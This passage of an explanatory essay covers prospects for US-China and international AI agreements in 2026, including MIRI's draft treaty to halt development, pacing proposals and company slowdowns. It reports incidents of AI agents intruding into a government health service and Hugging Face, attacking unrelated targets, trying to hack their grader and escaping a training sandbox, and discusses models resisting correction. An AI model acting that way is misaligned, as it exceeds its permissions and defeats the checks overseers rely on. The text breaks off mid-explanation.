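# Prospects for international agreements on advanced AI, and what governments discuss when they talk about AI risk

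## The risks, the technology and the kinds of agreement in question

International agreements on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are promises between states or AI companies to limit, check or give notice of what they do with the most capable systems. A few modest agreements exist, but officials, company heads and researchers disagree about whether governments should or could go further. Most of the debate concerns the United States and China, which are home to the leading developers and both treat AI as a field of economic and military competition.

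### Frontier AI and the computers behind it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer questions and, as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A model is essentially a very large file of numbers. To train a model, developers pass enormous amounts of text and other data through it, and later give it practice tasks with scored results, while an algorithm keeps adjusting the numbers to bring the outputs closer to what the developers want. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, is called inference. Training a given model is largely a single long effort, but inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model, so a company with many users may use more computing power for inference than for training.

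Both kinds of work need specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. The field's word for the computing power is compute. Analysts count it either in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips, and because chips differ in speed they often convert them to "H100-equivalents", after the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. One count leads to the other. An H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision common in training. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 of them for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) and gets 40% of that speed in practice:

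10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

The European Union's 2024 AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds and how long they have run can put an upper bound on the number of operations used for training there, without reading any code.

Many proposals start from chips and data centres because these are easier to track than algorithms or model files. People can carry algorithms in their heads, and anyone with access to a model file can copy it. Only a handful of factories make advanced chips, and running large numbers of them requires buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) confines its proposals to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several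 months, which covers frontier development and mass deployment but excludes smaller work.

The United States already licenses chip exports. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the most advanced Nvidia chip that could be sold to China was the second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That same week, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power, because renting lets them use chips without importing them.

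Counting chips has limits. The same hardware does training and inference, so the number of chips in a building does not show which of the two they are being used for. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed limit on compute restricts ability less over time. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, passes on some of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Once a developer has released an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, inspecting data centres cannot reverse the release.

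### Four risks that talks could address

The first risk is cyberattack. AI models can find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them, for both states and criminals. In the remarks AsiaOne carried, Bessent complained of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. Governments are victims of such attacks but also carry them out, and few would give up their own tools.

Biological misuse is simpler in that respect. The fear is that a model could guide people without specialist training through making a pathogen, and no government gains if terrorists succeed. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman discuss AI-enabled biological and cyber risks as concerns Americans and Chinese share, drawing on seven years of unofficial talks between experts from the two countries.

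AI could cause military accidents and escalation even when neither side wants a fight. Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence and propose targets, and a system that errs or leaves officers too little time to think could start or widen a conflict. Christopher LaRoche argues in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that Washington and Beijing have no shared criteria for when an AI incident deserves a warning, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

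Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The worry arises because developers shape a model's aims indirectly, by rewarding behaviour, and the resulting aims may differ from the ones they intended. A system with the wrong aims, if it is capable enough, has a reason to resist correction, because correction would stop it from achieving them. Many researchers think the danger would be greatest with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They also worry about automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI, because progress could become too fast for humans to oversee.

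Real events do not always fit one class. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. For the Australian agency this was a computer intrusion, but no human attacker was behind it, and for OpenAI it was a small failure of control, like other incidents at AI companies that became public that summer. A government would have to decide how to classify such an event before deciding whether to alert another government.

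### Why "near-term" and "longer-term" mislead

Officials and analysts usually group cyberattacks, misuse by non-state groups and military accidents as near-term security issues, meaning harms that current systems already make possible. They distinguish these from catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on a civilisational scale, which they associate mainly with loss of control and often call "longer-term". The division makes practical sense, since diplomats have long experience with hacking, terrorism and crisis management. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, the experts Lim and Kok (2026) consulted before the September summit in Washington saw room for cooperation in cybersecurity and crisis management.

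But the labels "near-term" and "longer-term" confuse when a harm might happen with how severe it would be. An engineered pandemic counts as near-term because present models might help someone start one, yet it could kill on a catastrophic scale. Loss of control counts as longer-term mainly because nobody has yet seen it happen on a large scale, but some of the people who build frontier AI expect it to become possible within years. *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026) reports that a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, a leading American developer, put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" over the next decade at 10%. In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief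 AI officer, has since warned that superintelligence is coming soon and finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint.

These forecasts, including the 10% figure, are personal judgements rather than measurements. The analysts whom ABC News interviewed disagreed about how likely such a catastrophe is. Developers also have a commercial interest in making their products seem powerful, although that is a poor explanation for supporting a slowdown. The forecasts matter for diplomacy because treaties can take years to negotiate. American and Soviet negotiators began talks on intermediate-range missiles in 1981 and had a treaty in 1987. If loss of control could become possible within a similar period, governments that want an agreement on it would have to start negotiating before they had seen the harm. They could wait for better evidence if it is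 decades away.

### The forms an agreement can take

Not every agreement is a treaty. The main forms differ in who makes the promise and in what happens if someone breaks it.

| Form | What the parties take on | An example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Binding treaty | A duty under international law | The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987: the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles and admitted each other's inspectors |
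| Political declaration | A public promise without legal force | The Helsinki Final Act of 1975: 35 states promised to respect one another's borders and their citizens' rights |
| Confidence-building measure | A modest practical step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding and leaves capabilities alone | The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis |
| Parallel national rules | Similar rules, which each state writes into its own law and enforces itself | The Basel Accord of 1988: central bankers settled on minimum capital for banks, and their countries then adopted it |
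| Agreement between companies | Promises among firms, with no state as a party | The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009: makers of synthetic DNA agreed to screen orders for dangerous sequences |

Legal force does not guarantee that an arrangement lasts. The United States left the missile treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it, while the hotline, which does not limit weapons, remained in place after the Soviet Union dissolved. Confidence-building measures are easy to agree on because they restrict nothing, but this also means they cannot slow anything down. Companies can move faster than governments, and technology executives signed their own accord on 29 September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). However, a firm that stays out of such an accord may win business from those that join, and competition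 law may forbid rivals to agree on holding back a product.

### What verification adds

Verification is how one party gains confidence that another is keeping an agreement, and its importance depends on what they have promised. A hotline needs almost no verification, because a state that never uses it gains no advantage over the other side. A limit on frontier AI development needs much more. Baker and colleagues argue that a state may refuse to hold back its own AI if it cannot trust its rivals to do the same, since it would fall behind strategically. Holding back alone would also give it little protection from some risks, such as an uncontrolled system, built carelessly in another country, that could do damage worldwide. With reliable checks, each side can make its restraint conditional on the other's.

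Verifying an agreement requires inspectors to confirm that the computing work a party declares is what the party claims it is, and that the party has no large undeclared projects. If a party refuses inspection, Baker and colleagues argue, others could presume a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The proposed verification methods range from security features in chips to protection for whistleblowers. In 2025, the technical methods still needed much research before they could withstand a party determined to cheat.

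Even perfect verification would show only that the parties had kept a rule, such as a limit on the number of operations in a training run, and not that models within the limit are safe. Some promises are also hard to check. According to Bessent, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. It is hard to see how a foreign observer could tell whether an officer had weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it.

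### What the US government means by "SI"

The term "Super Intelligence", or SI, is easy to misread in American documents since the autumn of 2026, because it can mean any AI. *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), a White House executive order of 29 September, directed federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". The order sets no new threshold of ability. Giella reports that it uses the definition of AI already in US law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. That definition would include a bank's credit-scoring program. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* applies the label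 to permits for data centres, technology exports and lessons for schoolchildren.

The "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which the two governments set up in September 2026, is a dialogue about AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the new term. But China's state news agency, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), announced a dialogue on "artificial intelligence" and a channel for "AI-related incidents". Both versions give the subject as risks and benefits, which is broad enough to include superintelligence in the industry's sense, though neither government has to raise it.

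### Where things stood in early December 2026

The United States and China had a dialogue on AI and had agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, but had not said publicly which incidents would count. According to Bessent, they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. They had accepted no limits on AI development. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

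There are five competing positions on what should come next. Some want a treaty that halts development before anyone builds superintelligence. Others favour pacing, a deliberate and reversible slowdown by agreement, so that safeguards can keep up. A third, more cautious group would settle for narrow agreements on incidents, misuse and military use. A fourth group distrusts such agreements and would rely on keeping a technological lead, or on deterrence. The fifth position, which China's government has adopted, is that all states should write the rules together.

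## The case for a treaty that halts development short of superintelligence

Supporters of a halt argue that superintelligence could kill or permanently disempower everyone if anyone builds it too early. Nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe, and a reckless developer in one country would endanger people in all the others. Supporters conclude that no one should build it until there is a known way to make it safe.

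The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with the reasons for each.

### Why supporters want to stop, and soon

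Scher and colleagues' pessimism starts with the way developers train models. Training produces up to trillions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them why a model acted as it did or how it will act in a new situation. They point out that developers have yet to solve much easier problems, such as stopping people from getting round a model's restrictions with a well-chosen prompt, or stopping models from exploiting loopholes in their tasks and lying to users. They expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a mistake.

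These failures show that current methods are unreliable, but not that a superintelligence would turn against people. Scher and colleagues argue that a modest probability of this is enough to justify a halt, and they do not try to prove it in full. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38% put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. They also note that nuclear regulators take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

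A halt in one country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but developers elsewhere could continue, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. They therefore want a worldwide halt led by the United States and China.

Proponents of a halt also argue against waiting for clearer signs of danger. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, and every year adds more chips for inspectors to find. Once a model exists that is dangerous merely to run, limits on training would no longer be enough. Inspectors would have to police inference too, which is more intrusive.

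In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence, so their draft treaty concentrated on training. They said that AI able to substantially automate AI research would call for controls on inference. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's use in the research. Del Schlangen cites the estimate in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). A treaty signed now would probably need controls on inference, and the draft has few.

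### What the draft bans, monitors and leaves free

The core of the draft is a set of limits on the number of operations in a training run.

| Training run | Rule | The authors' reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Free, with no report | Models of this size have seemed harmless, and hobbyists would not cross the line by accident |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> | The developer reports its code and data beforehand, uses only approved techniques, and needs written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site | Officials can see whether models are gaining ability at a given scale |
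| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned | The limit lies below the level at which the authors expect danger from 2025 methods, and leaves a margin for better ones |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10<sup>23</sup> | Banned | Anyone can already download many of these models, so states can prevent only large changes to them |

The proposed ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> training operations is low. The EU's presumption of systemic risk starts at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, ten times higher, and brings extra duties rather than a ban. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and would have been illegal under the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the ceiling. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but developers cannot confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas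 they can estimate the number of operations. The researchers call all their numbers best guesses that need further study.

Companies could keep running their existing models, as long as inspectors could confirm that they were using the chips for nothing else. The treaty's officials could also permit larger runs for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety testing.

To enforce the limits, states would have to know where the chips are. The draft requires owners to place any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared site. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. The threshold also fits the training limits, since 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. A lower threshold would catch more cheats but would be harder to enforce. The authors expect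 even 16 to be difficult, but they think the threshold might have to fall to eight.

States would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find these clusters, move them where necessary and submit a register, which they would then update every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely. Officials would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because chip production depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing them. Any factory that officials could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

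### Why the draft restricts research

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, which would soon undermine the ceiling. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today, 100 times the ceiling. If the trend continued, developers could train an equally capable model within the ceiling after

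ln(100) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required operations about sevenfold by itself.

The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research: better methods for training general-purpose models, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to make those chips. Officials would sort this work into "controlled" research, which could continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities.

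The restrictions on research are probably the hardest part of the treaty to draw up, even apart from checking compliance. A cheaper way to train a medical model may also be a cheaper way to train a general one. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is usually a bad idea, but they see no way to avoid it. Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

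### Who would run the treaty

An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the treaty and act only by unanimous agreement. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

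Other states would have little say, since they could recommend amendments but only the council could adopt them. An earlier draft treaty, published on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two MIRI researchers, gave them more influence. Under its *Article III*, a conference of all parties elected the council. The later design is quicker and reflects who leads in AI, but it asks some 190 states to accept rules on which they have no vote.

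The unanimity rule also protects the two most important parties, the United States and China. Any party could request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but the council would have to approve it unanimously, so either country could block an inspection on its own soil. The same rule seems to apply to a finding that either had broken the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for the MIRI draft, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would have to rely heavily on their own intelligence services, and each promises not to obstruct the other's monitoring.

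### Joining, staying out and leaving

The draft has no article on how states join. Scher and colleagues expect most states to follow once the United States and China lead, partly for access to chips. Members could own and make AI chips under supervision, while exporters would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but few governments recognise it as a state. It could accept the rules without signing, as it already accepts international nuclear inspections.

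A state that stayed out would still face enforcement. If credible evidence showed that any government or company was trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans, or appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft also authorises "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to keep the action proportionate, limit harm to civilians where practical, explain publicly what it was doing and stop once the threat had ended. It would not need the council's permission first. The council would review the action afterwards, presumably by the same unanimous vote, so the United States or China could block criticism of its own strike.

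Members could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that year they would have to hand over or disable their large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, they would remain subject to Protective Actions, so in practice they could not escape the ban by leaving the treaty. The authors acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger options, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

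### Who else has called for a ban

Before the MIRI draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) included a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

The best-known appeal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reported more than 50,000 signatures. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve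 Bannon, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). People with such different views could agree partly because the text is so brief. It sets no limit on operations, creates no enforcing body and makes no provision for force, so signing it does not mean endorsing MIRI's treaty.

In September 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, it would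 also direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, that employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, and that it has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

The bill defines its target more broadly than MIRI does. Scher and colleagues mean AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes systems that only match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It also bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research. Schlangen objects that this would outlaw models already in use, since the sponsors say today's AI can automate such research.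 That seems right on the bill's wording. The MIRI draft, by contrast, stops large new training runs but lets people keep the models they have. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the United Kingdom. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill and use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

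MIRI's researchers accept that governments are not ready for their treaty, but they argue in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) that political will can appear suddenly, for instance after a crisis or a near miss. They also sketch a gradual route, in which the United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and would start tracking chips at home. The two countries would then open secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles one of the early steps.

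### What the world would give up

A halt would deny people the benefits that more capable AI might bring, especially in medicine. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, along with losses to industry and financial markets and the end of the American lead. They reply that existing models and specialised research would continue, and that the risk from more capable AI outweighs the remaining losses.

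Whether it does depends on the size of the risk and the length of the halt. A rough calculation shows how. About 60 million people die each year. Make the most generous assumption about superintelligence, that it would end all those deaths at once, and suppose that a halt would remove a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive. The halt would then save more of those lives than it cost if it lasted less than about

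(0.10 × 8 billion) ÷ 60 million per year ≈ 13 years

If the risk were 1%, a halt of about 16 months would be justified. Expecting smaller benefits from superintelligence would justify a longer halt, and so would counting future generations, who would never be born if humanity went extinct. If a halt would only partly reduce the risk, a shorter one would be justified. Scher and colleagues want to be ready for a halt lasting decades, so they need a high estimate of the risk, a low estimate of the lost benefits or a strong concern for people not yet born.

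### Power in the hands of the enforcers

The treaty would give governments new powers over computing and science. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in laboratories. An authoritarian government could turn these powers against its critics.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest limiting the treaty's powers to narrow purposes, requiring transparency and keeping several states involved.

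The comparison between the dangers of enforcing a treaty and the dangers of superintelligence is persuasive for readers who expect superintelligence soon. It might kill everyone if its makers could not control it, or let them rule everyone if they could. For readers who think superintelligence is distant or impossible, the treaty would create real dangers through enforcement to prevent a speculative dictatorship. The draft's safeguards are also weak for everyone outside the two governments on the council, since no outside court or assembly could overrule them.

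### Force against states that refuse

The most serious objection is to the provision for military strikes. A state that never signed could have its data centres attacked even though it had broken no law it had accepted. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article concerns armed attack, and a training run is not an armed attack. Members would promise not to retaliate against a legitimate strike, but non-members would not, and some of them might have nuclear weapons.

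The draft's definitions increase this danger because any unauthorised training beyond the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose. A company that used 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train an ordinary chatbot would be presumed to be attempting this, even though developers had trained dozens of larger models by 2025 without disaster.

Scher and colleagues answer that states already use force against technologies they fear, and that some strategists would rely on the threat of sabotage without any treaty. They argue that written rules make the threat clearer and harder to abuse. Their precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, which was partly meant to weaken its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The Iraqi case also supports their critics, because American investigators later concluded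 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Evidence about a hidden training run could be just as misleading, and the draft lets a single government decide that the evidence is good enough to act on.

### When the halt would end

The draft has no expiry date and no test for lifting the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions but leave the details open: a record of several years of solving alignment problems (making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend), agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under worldwide monitoring. The 2025 Statement's conditions are equally vague, since it does not specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus or the public had approved.

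The authors argue for a long halt because nobody knows how hard the safety problem is. They write that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but might also not be enough. They doubt the plan, popular at AI companies, to have AI do the safety research quickly, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may already be too dangerous to trust with it.

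Even if the treaty's supporters are right, researchers may need to study more capable models to learn whether their safety methods work on them, and the treaty would stop developers from making those models. The exemption for safety testing could help, but the United States and China would both have to approve every exception. Both would also have to agree to end the halt, so either government could prolong it indefinitely, whether out of caution or because it expected to lose the race that followed.

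## The case for a coordinated and reversible slowdown

Supporters of pacing want developers to keep building more capable AI, but more slowly. They would first prepare the means of slowing down, such as common measurements and outside checks, and then use them when danger signs appeared. Once safeguards had improved, development could speed up again. Under the MIRI treaty, by contrast, large new training runs would stop and might not resume for decades.

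Anthropic's chief executive makes the best-known case for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that an extra year or two of work on current models, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk, because current models go wrong in ways researchers can learn from. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks and so gave researchers little to study. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

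Unlike a halt, pacing would keep giving researchers stronger models to study. But the argument assumes that a year or two would make a large difference, and Scher and colleagues are not sure that even five years would be enough. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how long the safety work will take, and nobody has a reliable estimate.

### How the idea spread in 2026

As late as June 2026, Amodei was asking for mandatory testing rather than a slowdown. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted the tests to cover risks such as loss of control and automated AI research, and thought tougher rules might become necessary later.

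In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems. In the more serious case, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task without being asked to. They also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Anthropic and other companies had similar but less severe incidents.

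Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same flaws could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The incident is better evidence for a narrower point than for this forecast: a leading developer's agents did serious things that nobody wanted, and its controls did not prevent them. Some people drew larger conclusions. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports an expert's view that the breach did not prove this claim by OpenAI's chief executive.

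On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They also wanted the government to back an international framework for doing so (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). Because the request was conditional, people could sign the statement without agreeing that it was already time to slow down.

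SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Willison (2026) gives a later figure of 1,324. Employees' signatures do not bind their employers, but the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The day after publication, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development.

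### What the companies announced and what they did

In his September essay, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down and set out three steps:

1. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

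He committed Anthropic only to the first step, which would make a slowdown easier to check but would not slow anything by itself. The company has since begun working with such evaluators.

In a post of 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that an AI agent had escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it from other systems. The pause shows that a leading developer can stop frontier work in response to a danger sign. But OpenAI acted on its own judgement, with no agreed rule on when to stop or what to fix before resuming.

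Anthropic announced its first delays on the same day as OpenAI's post. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research into making future models more capable (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). As of early December, the postponement was under way and the 14-day wait was still a promise about future models.

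Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the sensible response is to stop the car. A rough calculation supports at least the complaint about length. Suppose, as Häggström does, that AI has six more generations of Anthropic's models to go before it reaches the levels of greatest concern:

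6 × 14 days = 84 days

6 × 60 to 90 days = 360 to 540 days

The longer waits would total 12 to 18 months, within the range that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. The voluntary waits would total less than three months. Both figures are upper limits on the delay, because human researchers and older models could keep working during each wait.

### What developers could slow

A slowdown could apply to either of the two stages of training, to the research behind them, or to the release of finished models. In the first stage, pretraining, developers train a model on text. The second, post-training, covers everything after that and consists largely of reinforcement learning on scored tasks.

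| Activity | A possible limit | How progress could continue or catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A ceiling on operations, or on how well a model predicts text | Researchers find better methods and save them for later |
| Post-training | A ceiling on the finished model's ability | Developers may learn that a model is over the ceiling only once they have built it |
| Automated AI research | A wait before a new model helps build the next one | Older models and human researchers carry on |
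| Compute for research | A shift of chips from research to other work | Companies can shift the chips back |
| Deployment | A delay between training and release | Stronger models accumulate inside the company |

Almost every kind of slowdown lets some unused capacity for progress build up. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, call this an overhang. If companies keep discovering better training methods but may not use them, the first company to break the rules, or a rival that stole the methods, could catch up very quickly. They argue that an overhang does net harm only if the harm from the later burst of progress outweighs the benefit of the time gained, and that the parties could lift the limits gradually. They would also like to limit research into better pretraining methods,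 which would bring back one of the hardest parts of the MIRI treaty, deciding what researchers may study.

### When to slow down and when to speed up

A pacing agreement could let development continue until a warning sign appears. The sign might be another incident like the one in July, or evidence that AI is doing most of the work of improving AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research that AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute.

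The alternative is to set a limit in advance and require developers to stop there until they can show that their safeguards are good enough. This puts the burden of proof on the developer and avoids an argument during an emergency about whether an incident is serious enough to justify a stop. However, someone has to choose what to measure and what number to set as the limit.

Either design requires companies to share information promptly. On 24 November, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of figures that OpenAI had just released on how well its models predict text. It found that improvement on this measure had been about seven times faster since February 2026. Outsiders had to wait about nine months to see this danger sign.

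### Perplexity as the measure

OpenAI released those figures on 22 November, when Pachocki proposed that developers set common limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads a passage one word fragment at a time and, before each fragment, assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The tester records the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. Suppose that for three fragments these probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The "loss" is the average of their negative logarithms, and perplexity is the number *e* raised to that power:

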